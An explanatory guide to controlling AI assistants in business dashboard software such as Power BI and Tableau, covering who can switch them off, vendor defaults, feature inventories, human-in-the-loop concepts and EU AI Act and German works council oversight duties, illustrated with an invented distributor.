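# Who can switch an AI assistant in business dashboard software on or off, and how to keep a human in control of it

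## What an embedded assistant is and where its switches are

A business dashboard is a screen of charts, tables and headline figures that software updates as a company's data changes. A sales dashboard might show revenue by region, the month's largest orders and the customers who have not ordered recently. Microsoft's Power BI and Salesforce's Tableau are two widely used products for building dashboards. Readers who wanted a figure the charts did not show used to ask an analyst. Both products now include an AI assistant that takes such questions in ordinary language. An assistant here means an AI feature inside other software that answers questions or carries out tasks on request.

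Assistants differ in how much information they can draw on. The most limited use is summarizing: Tableau's assistant can write a short account of what a dashboard covers and point out, chart by chart, a trend, an outlier or the few customers who account for most of a total. Users can also type questions, which it answers from the dashboard's underlying data source, so they can get figures that no chart displays. In Microsoft's Power BI, one version of the assistant, Copilot, answers questions about the open report, and another searches everything the user is allowed to open. If a question has nothing to do with the company's data, Copilot answers from the language model's general knowledge in the same chat, so a hurried reader could easily miss the change of source.

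Some assistants, called agents, can take actions themselves, such as sending email or changing records. Microsoft's *Operations agent actions* describes an agent that was still in preview (an early public release) in mid-2026. It monitors data for conditions that match goals its creator has set, and recommends a response in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. If a person approves, it can run a piece of code or start a workflow in Power Automate, a Microsoft tool that chains steps across several applications. The line between answering and acting is not always clear. When a report's author asks Copilot to adjust a report page, Copilot deletes the page and replaces it with a new one, according to Microsoft's guide to how Copilot works.

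Calder Supply is an invented but fairly ordinary distributor of plumbing and heating parts. It has 1,200 employees, 300 of whom can see its Power BI sales dashboard. At first the dashboard's assistant only answers questions. Later, Calder may let it email customers and edit their records, which would make it an agent.

Several people at Calder, as well as Microsoft, have some control over the assistant. The company has a tenant, its own separate account on Microsoft's cloud service with all its users and settings. A tenant administrator in the IT department controls the tenant-wide settings. The dashboard runs on a capacity, a block of paid computing power in Microsoft Fabric (the data platform that includes Power BI), and the capacity has its own administrator and some of its own settings. The dashboard's files are in a workspace, a shared folder of reports and data with its own administrators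 and members. The sales operations manager is the content owner, the person responsible for this dashboard.

### The path of one question

Suppose a sales representative at Calder opens the dashboard and asks which northern customers have cut their orders this quarter. The software bundles her question with the chat so far, a note about which screen she is on, and her access token, which lets software act in another system until the token expires or someone revokes it.

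Copilot then uses her token to gather material for the model's answer, such as table and column names or the figures in a chart. Microsoft gives Copilot no system account, so it can retrieve only what she could open. This limit protects Calder's data only as well as Calder's permissions do. If someone has given all 300 viewers access to the margin on every account, Copilot can find those margins for any viewer in seconds.

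The software then sends the question and the gathered material to Azure OpenAI, where Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. For a question about data, it can call the model twice. The model first writes a query, which the software runs against Calder's data, and then summarizes the result in plain words. Microsoft's software filters the response and shows it to the representative. She cannot edit the query before it runs, and the answer doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Asking the same question again can produce a different answer.

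In certain cases the software keeps the prompt and the gathered material for 48 hours, with one copy in the tenant's home region for auditing. Administrators can also see how much computing power each user's requests consumed, so they can identify heavy users of Copilot but learn very little about its answers.

The table sets out what someone can switch off at each point, drawing on the documentation of Microsoft and Tableau.

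| Point on the path | What someone can switch off there | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User | This person's right to use the assistant | Tenant administrator; in Tableau also the project leader or content owner |
| Dashboard | The assistant, for the tenant or one capacity; in Tableau, for one dashboard | Tenant or capacity administrator; in Tableau, the site administrator and the dashboard's author |
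| Permission check | This person's access to the report or to some of its rows | Workspace administrator or content owner |
| Data | Fields, tables and report pages, by hiding them from the assistant | Content owner |
| Model supplier | The connection to the model | Microsoft for Power BI; the customer's server administrator for Tableau Server |
| Answer | Nothing in the vendor's filters, though the user can ignore the answer | Vendor |
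| Log | Saved chat history, where the assistant keeps one | The user, who can delete it; otherwise Fabric's data agents keep it for 28 days |

The two vendors differ most in the model supplier's row. A Power BI customer cannot choose the model, see how Microsoft has configured it, or intercept the gathered data on its way to the model. On Tableau Server, the version that customers run themselves, the administrator connects the company's own OpenAI or Azure OpenAI account. Since version 2026.3, the administrator can instead send requests through a gateway, a checkpoint where the company can log them, limit their number and see which user sent each one. That gives the customer a switch between the dashboard and the model, but also more to look after, because these requests bypass the layer that can mask personal data in Tableau's cloud version.

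### Five things "off" can mean

When someone at Calder reports that the assistant is off, the first possibility is that the button is only hidden. In Power BI, whoever publishes an app (a packaged set of reports for a particular audience) can choose whether Copilot appears in that app's menu. Removing it from the menu blocks only that way of opening it. Microsoft treats the chat pane beside each report and the full-screen version as separate experiences with their own requirements. Users can also connect Fabric's data agents, which answer questions using selected data, to services outside Fabric, where the Power BI menu has no effect.

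Disabling the feature goes further, and it is probably what most people have in mind. One tenant setting covers both Copilot and agents in Fabric. Microsoft ships it on by default, while Tableau ships its AI features off until an administrator turns them on. But turning off an assistant in one product may leave the same data available through another. In a May notice, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, would start using Power BI reports to answer questions for customers in its Frontier programme. Administrators disable this in the Microsoft 365 admin center, which is separate from Fabric's settings. An August update from Microsoft (2026) added worldwide environments to the schedule. Calder's tenant administrator could turn Copilot off in Fabric and tell the board so, and staff could still use another program to ask questions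 about the sales data.

An assistant can also be off for just one person. An administrator can restrict Copilot to members of certain security groups, so a representative who leaves the group loses the assistant while her colleagues keep it. People with less authority than the administrator can sometimes reverse such a decision. In Tableau Server, an administrator can let users who lack the necessary permissions request them from inside the dashboard. According to Tableau, the request goes by email to the owner of the content or project, who can grant it.

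Revoking the assistant's credentials means cancelling the passes and keys it uses to get into other systems. In Calder's first phase there is little to revoke, because Copilot uses each user's token. There is more to revoke with an agent that emails customers. Microsoft's operations agent works with the identity and permissions of the person who created it, so cutting off that identity could also cut off an employee. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent an identity separate from the human who launched it, with permissions for its task only and credentials that expire. An agent with no valid credentials might still chat, draft and recommend, but it could no longer get into the customer database.

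Finally, the supplier may withdraw the model. The assistant then fails, even if the button is still there and every permission is in order. It can fail this way through neglect. Tableau warns administrators who pick their own models to update the setting when a model loses support, because otherwise their users will lose the assistant. Nobody at Calder could prevent or reverse a withdrawal. After a withdrawal, the agent's permissions and credentials would stay in place, ready for use if the supplier restored the model or connected a new one.

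### In the loop, on the loop, override and stop

Switches settle whether the assistant runs. Another set of terms describes what people do while it is running.

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, or each action of a given kind, before it happens. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the phrase in much the same way. At Calder, the agent drafts an email offering a 15 percent discount to a customer whose orders have fallen. The account manager changes the discount to 10 percent, and the email goes out only after she approves it. Microsoft's operations agent works the same way. The recipient of a Teams message can adjust the values in a recommendation and then selects Yes or No. After a Yes, the action runs with the permissions of the agent's creator, not those of the approver. An account manager who has no right to edit credit limits could therefore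 approve a change to one, if she has write access to the agent and its creator has the right to make the change.

Other writers use the phrase more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any arrangement in which people give feedback, check output, make decisions or label data. When Microsoft announced its operations agents, it promised to keep a human in the loop "while enabling automation when desired". A buyer still has to ask which actions wait for approval.

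A human is on the loop when they watch the system and can intervene but do not approve each action. Calder's sales supervisor might watch a running list of the agent's edits to customer records, notice that the agent has begun merging the records of two firms with similar names, and step in. Any merges it made before she looked have already gone through. This depends on her keeping up, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

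To override is to reject, change or reverse one output or action while the system keeps running. The supervisor who separates the two merged firms again has overridden the agent, which carries on with its other work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, says it is a common mistake to assume that operators have real authority to override. Some operators who can override a system hold back because they fear it will turn out to have been right, and others because they feel unqualified to argue with it. Sometimes people lack the power altogether. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied it.

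Stopping the assistant means preventing any further action, including the rest of any work it has started. If the assistant has sent 40 of 200 emails quoting the wrong price, a stop ensures that the other 160 are not sent. Turning off the Copilot setting might not do that. Copilot triggers data refreshes and email subscriptions, which Microsoft bills separately from Copilot itself, through their usual channels in Fabric. This suggests that they run as separate jobs and could continue after Copilot is turned off. Calder's stop would have to halt those jobs too.

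## Finding the assistants and checking which are already on

Calder has to find its assistants before it can decide who controls them. The tenant administrator is the obvious person to do this, because most of the switches are in portals that only administrators can open. She needs an inventory with one row for each AI feature rather than each product, since Power BI alone has several AI features with separate switches.

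For each feature she records:

1. the product it belongs to
2. the AI feature itself
3. whether it is on or off, and the date she checked
4. who put it in that state, whether a named colleague or the vendor
5. what data it can reach
6. what it can do: answer questions, edit content or act in other systems
7. where else people can call it from, such as a chat program or a phone app

The third entry has to come from the live portal, and preferably also from checking the product in an ordinary user's account. Documentation gives only the vendor's default, and even the portal's setting can be ambiguous. Power Apps, Microsoft's tool for building business applications, has a Copilot chat setting with the values On, Off and Default. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot for app users in model-driven apps*, Default means off under a Power Apps licence and on under a licence for Dynamics 365, its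 sales and customer-service software, so recording only "Default" in the inventory doesn't show whether the chat is on.

Usage reports can reveal features that people have forgotten. Microsoft shows administrators of Power Platform, the family of tools that includes Power Apps, how many people use certain AI features and which agents are most active. But the list includes only ten agents and omits any that staff built with Microsoft 365 Agent Builder. An agent that someone runs once a quarter would probably not appear.

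The fourth entry matters because Microsoft has repeatedly changed settings that nobody had touched, while leaving alone those that an administrator had set.

### How features come on without a local decision

At first, an administrator had to switch on Copilot in Power BI. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it would be on by default for all tenants from May 20. The company had stopped storing prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for misuse, a practice that had put off many customers, and it now kept EU customers' data inside the EU. Microsoft told administrators that the change would reach tenants that had never modified the setting, between late May and mid-June. The change also gave capacity administrators control of the setting, and tenant administrators could not take it back until Microsoft changed that rule in May 2025.

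The standalone, full-screen Copilot came next. Besides reports, it can search data agents and semantic models (the organized data and calculations behind a report). Pinheiro announced in *Standalone Copilot in Power BI will be turned on by default* that Microsoft would enable it from September 5, 2025 in every tenant where Copilot was already on. Unless it opted out in time, a company that had accepted an assistant for the report on the screen would also get one that covered everything its staff could open.

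Microsoft turned on a third setting by default from February 12, 2026, according to its *Tenant setting update* (2026). The setting lets administrators designate a "Copilot capacity", which puts many users' Copilot use on one bill. A Microsoft training module, *Enable Copilot in Microsoft Fabric*, explains that the administrator of such a capacity can give people Copilot even for reports stored where it would not otherwise work. Microsoft left existing capacities as they were, so nobody gained an assistant that day, but capacity administrators gained a way to give people one.

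The change that lets Microsoft 365 Copilot answer from Power BI reports was due to reach customers worldwide by early September 2026. Microsoft revised its notice of the change six times between May and August, and the notice expired on October 12. Administrators will no longer find it among the active announcements, so Calder has good reason to keep its own copies.

### Turning a setting on to keep it off

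To opt out of these Microsoft changes and keep the standalone Copilot off, an administrator had to turn it on before the rollout date and then immediately turn it off again. The May 2024 and February 2026 changes both worked this way, though in May 2024 the administrator also had to save the setting after each step.

This is probably because Microsoft's software treats an "off" that someone chose differently from an "off" that is only the starting value. If nobody has ever touched the switch, Microsoft assumes the customer hasn't decided, and the new default applies. Turning the switch on and then off again leaves it off but records a choice. Pinheiro describes this as telling Microsoft that the customer prefers to enable the feature later, so even a company that never wants the feature has to record its refusal as a postponement.

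Having Copilot on for a few seconds probably exposes very little, since Microsoft warns that newly enabled tenant settings can take up to an hour to take effect. In 2024 Microsoft also offered the alternative of enabling Copilot only for a security group containing the administrators, which has the advantage of looking deliberate to the next person who opens the portal. After a rollout, the administrator can simply turn the feature off.

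SharePoint, Microsoft's software for shared documents and internal websites, had a similar change in June 2026, when the default for its Copilot was to move from no sites to all sites. Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* advises administrators who have never changed the setting to select "no sites" again, even though it is already selected. Its author, an engineer who works with these products, would not trust the rollout to keep that choice and suggests setting a reminder to check afterwards. Calder could do the same after every notice.

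### Whether the standalone Copilot is on today

Microsoft's pages conflict on whether the standalone Copilot is on by default. In June 2026, Microsoft's settings page still listed it as disabled by default. In an April 2026 version of the training module, Microsoft lists it as enabled since September 2025 and tells administrators who don't want it to turn it off manually.

Microsoft's settings page also listed the feature as disabled in November 2025, two months after the announced change. The listing may be out of date, but someone has edited the page since then, correcting the default for Copilot capacities and adding a sentence to the standalone Copilot's own entry. Another possibility is that "disabled" describes a new tenant, and that the September rollout changed the setting once, in the tenants that had Copilot on at the time. Microsoft's *Standalone Copilot experience in Power BI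 (preview)* fits that reading, since it still tells administrators to turn the feature on if they want to try it.

The standalone version is probably on for a tenant like Calder's, which had Copilot on in September 2025 and did not opt out. The documents don't make clear whether it is on for a company that adopted Copilot later. In either case, checking the actual state in the portal takes about a minute.

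### The case for each default

In Tableau, by contrast, every AI feature is off by default. In Tableau Cloud, the version that Tableau hosts, a site administrator turns features on one at a time, and most also need a connection to an account with Tableau's parent company, Salesforce. The dashboard assistant, still in beta, requires a further opt-in. The administrator can limit some features to a single group of users. Colleagues outside the group may still see the assistant's icon and get an error when they click it, so the icon doesn't prove that a person has access.

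Qlik, another dashboard vendor, is similarly cautious about some AI features that have to process data in another region. Even after an administrator allows this, permission to use several of these features stays at "Not allowed" until someone changes it, according to Qlik's *Enabling cross-region inference*.

The argument for turning assistants on by default is convenience. Microsoft presented the 2024 change as a way to improve users' experience and productivity, and a company whose only administrator is busy might otherwise wait months for a useful tool. For Tableau's full setup, a customer may first have to activate a Salesforce account, turn on its data service and configure the masking of personal data. The default is also less alarming for Copilot than for an assistant with its own access, because Copilot can use only data that the user could already open.

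The best argument against having the assistant on by default comes from Microsoft. Copilot is on by default for the entire tenant, but Microsoft warns that enabling it that widely without planning can increase the load on paid computing capacity and bring other risks. It advises preparing first, then enabling Copilot for selected groups and workspaces. It also warns that the standalone Copilot may give limited or inaccurate answers if nobody has prepared the data. When the assistant is on by default, users can get it before anyone has done that work.

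Off is the better default for a company that has to answer for what its assistant does. Employees have to wait until an administrator turns the assistant on, but that step gives the company an occasion to record who decided and why. When the assistant is on by default, a company that missed the notice can have it running without knowing there was anything to decide.

Even if an assistant is off by default, the model behind it can change after an administrator turns it on. On Tableau Server, a customer that accepts the recommended OpenAI models gets new ones automatically whenever Tableau changes its recommendation.

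### Features that administrators could not fully remove

Administrators have been unable to turn off some AI features themselves. In a support article about Power Apps, Microsoft states that only its support staff can turn off Copilot features that have reached general availability (full release). Customers could disable features that were still in preview, so an administrator could lose that ability when a feature was fully released.

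Collins wrote in *Disable Copilot for Makers in Power Apps* (2024) that the visible switch had stopped working for people who build apps. Someone who relied on the admin portal would have seen "off" while the Copilot features stayed on. The advice to contact support was also out of date, but administrators could turn the features off with a command in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool.

Microsoft has since added more switches. Its *Copilot Settings being added for in-app agent features* (2025) lists five settings that Power Apps was to obey from October 2025, covering chat, data entry, data exploration, data visualization and summaries. Microsoft made all of these functions except chat generally available in April 2026, according to its *Making business apps smarter with AI, Copilot and agents in Power Apps* (2026). A notice from the same month, reproduced as itelio's *new model-driven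 app settings for Data entry, Data exploration, and Summary*, announced settings that would let administrators disable those three functions, with a gradual rollout from April 20.

So the old rule that only support can turn off a finished feature no longer applies to those three. The notice doesn't cover every Copilot feature in Power Apps. Under it, some controls also move from the environment-wide page to the settings of individual apps, where an administrator using last year's instructions may not look. Calder's administrator should turn each switch off, sign in as an ordinary user to check that the feature is gone, and contact support if it isn't.

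An administrator can turn Copilot off for all of Power BI but cannot turn off just one use of it, such as help with writing queries.

The Copilot app in Windows is separate from the assistant in Power BI, but employees can still paste sales figures into the app. From April 2026, Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) let administrators uninstall it, but only if Microsoft 365 Copilot is also on the device, the user did not install the Copilot app personally, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. Administrators therefore can't use the policy to remove the app from people who have used it recently, who are presumably the ones they worry about most. Users can also reinstall the app afterwards.

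Besides chat, the app includes Cowork, a feature that can take actions for the user. An administrator can set a policy that forces those actions on or off (Microsoft, 2026). If the administrator doesn't set the policy, each user decides.

### The second route to the same data

A company could do all this for its dashboards and still miss a Fabric data agent that an employee has built on the same data. People can use a data agent from Microsoft 365 Copilot, from Copilot Studio or Foundry (two Microsoft tools for building agents), or through MCP, a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. Answers sent this way may leave the region where the company keeps its Fabric data, and the other service's terms then apply to them.

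To publish a data agent, its creator only has to select an option that adds it to the Agent Store in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Colleagues can then question it in Teams or share the link. Each user's permissions still apply. The wording of an answer can change because a second model in Microsoft 365 Copilot writes the final reply. The creator can ask for the answer to be passed on unchanged, but Microsoft says some change is inevitable. An agent made in Copilot Studio can also use a data agent, and customers can deploy that agent in Teams or on websites.

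None of this would show up in a check of the sales dashboard, so the administrator has to start from the data. For each important dataset, she finds the data agents that use it and asks their creators where they published the agents. She also has to open the Microsoft 365 admin center, where the "Fabric data in Microsoft 365 Copilot" setting controls Copilot's use of Power BI reports. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) added another setting there for data in Dataverse, the database behind many Power Apps applications.

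The two routes also depend on different switches. A data agent needs Fabric's main Copilot setting to be on, so turning that setting off should disable the agent wherever people call it from. Microsoft 365 Copilot can answer from Power BI reports even for users without access to Copilot in Fabric.

Companies often find agents they did not know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. In the previous year, 82 percent had discovered at least one unknown agent, and 41 percent had done so several times. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

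The Alliance's headline that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents overstates the survey answers, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown. The finding may also be consistent with the 68 percent who were highly confident that they could see their agents, since a company that searches well will find more. The Alliance considers the two results contradictory. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that companies found previously unknown agents most often in internal automation (51 percent) and on language-model platforms (47 percent). The figure for online business software with built-in automation, the category closest to dashboards, was 40 percent.

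### Calder's inventory

Calder's tenant administrator made her inventory in the first week of December 2026, expecting to find one assistant. Microsoft had turned on most of the ones she found, but a stock planner had built a data agent in the spring and shared it in Teams without anyone in IT knowing. She also applied the Windows policy that removes the Copilot app, but the app remained on 90 laptops. The inventory includes a row for the planned agent that will email customers, which nobody has created yet. She will repeat the check every month and after any vendor notice that mentions a default setting.

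| Product and AI feature | State | Who set it | Data it reaches | What it can do | Where else people can call it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power BI: Copilot beside a report | On for everyone | Microsoft, 2024 | The open report and the data behind it | Answer, summarize; edit pages for report authors | Power BI Desktop |
| Power BI: standalone Copilot | On for everyone | Microsoft, September 2025 | Every report, semantic model and data agent the user may open | Search, answer, summarize | Power BI phone app; Microsoft 365, through the Power BI agent |
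| Fabric: right to designate a Copilot capacity | On, not yet used | Microsoft, February 2026 | None by itself | Let a capacity administrator give people Copilot | Not applicable |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: Fabric data | On for the 60 staff with a premium licence | Microsoft, September 2026 | Power BI reports and semantic models the user may open | Answer | Not applicable; this is itself a second route to the sales data |
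| Fabric: stock data agent | On | Stock planner, April 2026 | Stock and order tables | Answer | Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot; creator to confirm any others |
| Power Apps: data entry help in the returns app | On | Microsoft | Returns forms and records | Suggest entries for a form | Unknown; administrator to test Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Windows: Copilot app | On 90 laptops | Users, or Windows where the removal conditions did not apply | Whatever the user types or pastes | Chat and browse; act through Cowork if the user allows it | Any laptop where a user reinstalls it |
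| Tableau Cloud (two marketing analysts): all AI features | Off | Tableau's default; nobody has changed it | None | Nothing | Tableau Desktop and Tableau Prep, if someone turns it on |
| Planned customer email agent | Not created | Sales operations manager has proposed it | Customer records and sales data | Send email and edit records | To be decided before launch |

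## Checking whether the law requires a human overseer

Calder has two branches in Germany, so the EU's AI Act applies to the assistants its staff use there. The Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between the provider, the company that supplies an AI system, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. For business software, that usually means a system whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment and access to credit.

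The classification depends on the purpose rather than the product, so the same assistant can be high-risk in one use and not in another. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives six questions to work through:

1. Is the software an AI system?
2. What does the provider intend it for?
3. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one?
4. Does its purpose appear in Annex III?
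5. If so, does an exception apply?
6. Does a transitional rule apply?

Most of the detail comes from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. They are not binding, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by November 20, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### An assistant that summarizes sales

Summarizing Calder's sales is not a use listed in Annex III, so the Act does not require a human overseer when Copilot does it.

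The answer is less clear when the figures are about individual sales representatives. Annex III covers AI systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), either systematic monitoring or systematic evaluation is enough, and performance includes simple counts such as tasks completed. A system that compares a worker's sales with the company average is not high-risk if only the worker sees the result.

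Managers can receive some figures too. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that compiles employees' attendance records into monthly dashboards for their managers. The system falls within Annex III but qualifies for an exception because it only organizes what employees have entered and does not score or flag anyone. A Copilot table of each representative's monthly sales looks similar. But if the sales manager asks which representatives are underperforming, Copilot has to evaluate them, and the comparison no longer holds. Anyone who can use the chat box can ask that question, so Calder's safest course is to hide representatives' names from the assistant.

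### An assistant that scores staff

Suppose the sales operations manager wants an assistant to score each representative on sales, response times and customer ratings. The company would use the scores to choose candidates for promotion and to give the best leads to the highest scorers. Both uses are high-risk, since Annex III includes decisions on promotion and the allocation of tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a similar case, in which a law firm's system scores junior lawyers on billing, turnaround times and responsiveness to email, then uses the score to share out client work.

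Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in Annex III can escape the high-risk category if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed promotion report
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
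- prepares material for an assessment, such as by indexing or searching files

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. Calder's scoring assistant does this, so it is high-risk even if it plays only a small part in the final decision.

The system would still be high-risk if a manager approved every promotion. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a company cannot also use it as a reason for calling the system low-risk. Using one tool to calculate the scores and another to hand out the leads would not help either, because the Commission assesses connected systems together if their combined output shapes decisions about people. Calder could avoid the high-risk category for task allocation by using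 neutral criteria, such as a representative's availability or distance from the customer.

Calder also sells on credit, and many of its customers are self-employed plumbers. Annex III also lists assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and sole traders count as individuals. An assistant that assesses a plumber's business using only business data is outside the category, but it could become high-risk if it also used data about the plumber's personal finances.

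It isn't always clear which company is the provider. If Microsoft's documents and marketing consistently ruled out scoring staff, a customer that used Copilot to score staff anyway would be giving it a new purpose and might take on the provider's duties. If a vendor promotes a tool for almost any use, the tool itself may count as high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) warns that a vendor cannot avoid this with a disclaimer in its terms of service. Calder should therefore settle the question with Microsoft in writing before anyone starts scoring staff.

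### When the duties begin

The oversight duties for Annex III systems start on December 2, 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2, 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Legislators chose a fixed date rather than tying it to the completion of technical standards, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension.

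A high-risk system already in use on that date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Calder could stay exempt by launching its scoring assistant before then, but this would be a weak plan for cloud software because the vendor controls the design and may change it at any time.

Several other duties already apply:

- Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices, including most uses of AI to recognize employees' emotions at work.
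- Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the July amendment, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
- Since August 2, 2026, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The grace period for older systems ended on December 2, 2026.

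The last two matter for Calder's planned email agent. The legal blog Data Protection Report points out that a company that puts its own brand on a chatbot can count as a provider for these purposes. The blog also reported that most EU countries were not on track to set up their enforcement authorities by the August deadline, so enforcement may be slow to start.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

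Article 14 of the Act concerns the design of a high-risk system. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, and it can do both. Paragraph 4, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
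- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

At Calder, the power to disregard an output means the sales director can promote someone the assistant ranked ninth. Reversing an output requires more of the software. If the assistant has already moved 50 customers from one representative to another, someone must be able to move them back, so the software needs a record of who had them before.

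The stop button has to bring the assistant to a halt in a safe state. An assistant that stopped halfway through reassigning customers, leaving some with two representatives and others with none, would hardly be in one. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that the Act does not define a safe state. Perez adds that other systems may still carry out instructions that an agent sent before it stopped.

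Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An analyst who understands the scores would therefore also need the authority to suspend the assistant, and a director who has that authority but has never learned how the assistant works would need training.

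| Matter | What the provider must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and explain the measures in the instructions | Assign suitable people and follow the instructions |
| Individual outputs | Make it possible to disregard, override or reverse them | Give the overseers authority to do so |
| Stopping | Supply a stop button or similar procedure | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system may present a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
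| Logs | Design the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Employees | Supply information that the deployer can use in its data protection assessment | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

The six-month rule could be a problem for assistants like Fabric's data agents, which keep chat history for only 28 days. Chat history may not count as a log under the Act, and the rule covers only logs the deployer controls. Still, a company that wants to use such an assistant for a high-risk purpose should find out which records it can export and start exporting them before the vendor deletes them.

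The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A representative who missed a promotion could then ask Calder for a clear explanation of how the score was used in the decision.

If Calder became the provider by giving Copilot a new purpose, it would have to meet the requirements in the middle column for software that Microsoft built and runs. Microsoft would generally have to give Calder information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that the Act intends this help for proving compliance rather than stopping the system. Calder could therefore become responsible for stopping Copilot even though Microsoft is better able to do it.

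### Who may order a stop, and who may end it

The Act does not specify who in a company may press the stop button, and Perez found that no public authority may press it either. Authorities can make a company correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and can have its use disabled, but the company may have up to fifteen working days to act. This might be quick enough for an unfair scoring formula, but it would be far too slow for an agent sending wrong prices to customers.

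The deployer also judges for itself when it has to suspend use. It must do so when it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even though the deployer is following the provider's instructions. The deployer usually cannot inspect the model, so it may not know enough to recognize the risk. The Act doesn't require anyone in particular to approve a restart, and it doesn't specify what evidence an approver would need.

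Perez examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping an AI system: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The others use measures such as suspending a service or, in California, cancelling a customer's licence to use the system.

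The count somewhat understates how often the law requires a human overseer. The forty documents include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots that all address much the same problem, and several voluntary documents that could hardly contain a binding requirement. If the chatbot laws count as one, seven of 28 documents have such a requirement. More importantly, none of the forty settles who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence.

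Critics also say the law may leave an employee to take the blame for a system she cannot control, and they call such a person a "liability sponge". The Commission describes a ride-hailing platform that formally has human oversight, but the algorithm sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change the result. If something went wrong there, the person named as overseer would be easy to blame.

Article 26 gives the overseer some protection, because it requires the company to give her authority and support. But it doesn't specify how much authority is enough, and it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her after an accident.

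The case for leaving these points open is that organizations differ. Article 26 expressly lets deployers decide how to organize their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A bank might give its risk department the power to stop an assistant, but a distributor like Calder may not have a risk department. If the law named a particular officer, many companies would give someone the title without changing anything else.

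That is a good reason not to prescribe a job title, but it doesn't explain why the Act has no rule on restarting. A law could require every deployer to name someone and write down the conditions for resuming use, but still let the company choose the person. Vietnam's law is more precise, at least about stopping a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, which can also demand a suspension.

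### When worker representatives have a say

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers only about high-risk AI systems, and it does not require the workers' agreement. National law can go further. The recitals on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* page confirm that existing duties to inform and consult workers still apply. EU countries may also keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers, according to the marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

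Germany is the strongest example for Calder. Employees there can elect a works council, which represents them in dealings with the employer. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Section 90 also requires the employer to inform and consult the council in good time about plans to use AI in working processes.

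These rights already apply, whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. Calder's administrators can see who uses Copilot most, so a works council would have a good argument that Calder needs its consent even for the assistant that only summarizes sales. Microsoft turned that assistant on by default in 2024, and Calder may never have asked the council. A council that was bypassed can ask a labour court to order the employer to stop using the system, so the council belongs on Calder's list of those who can have an assistant switched off.

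### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies today. Its Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person when a computer makes them without meaningful human involvement. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

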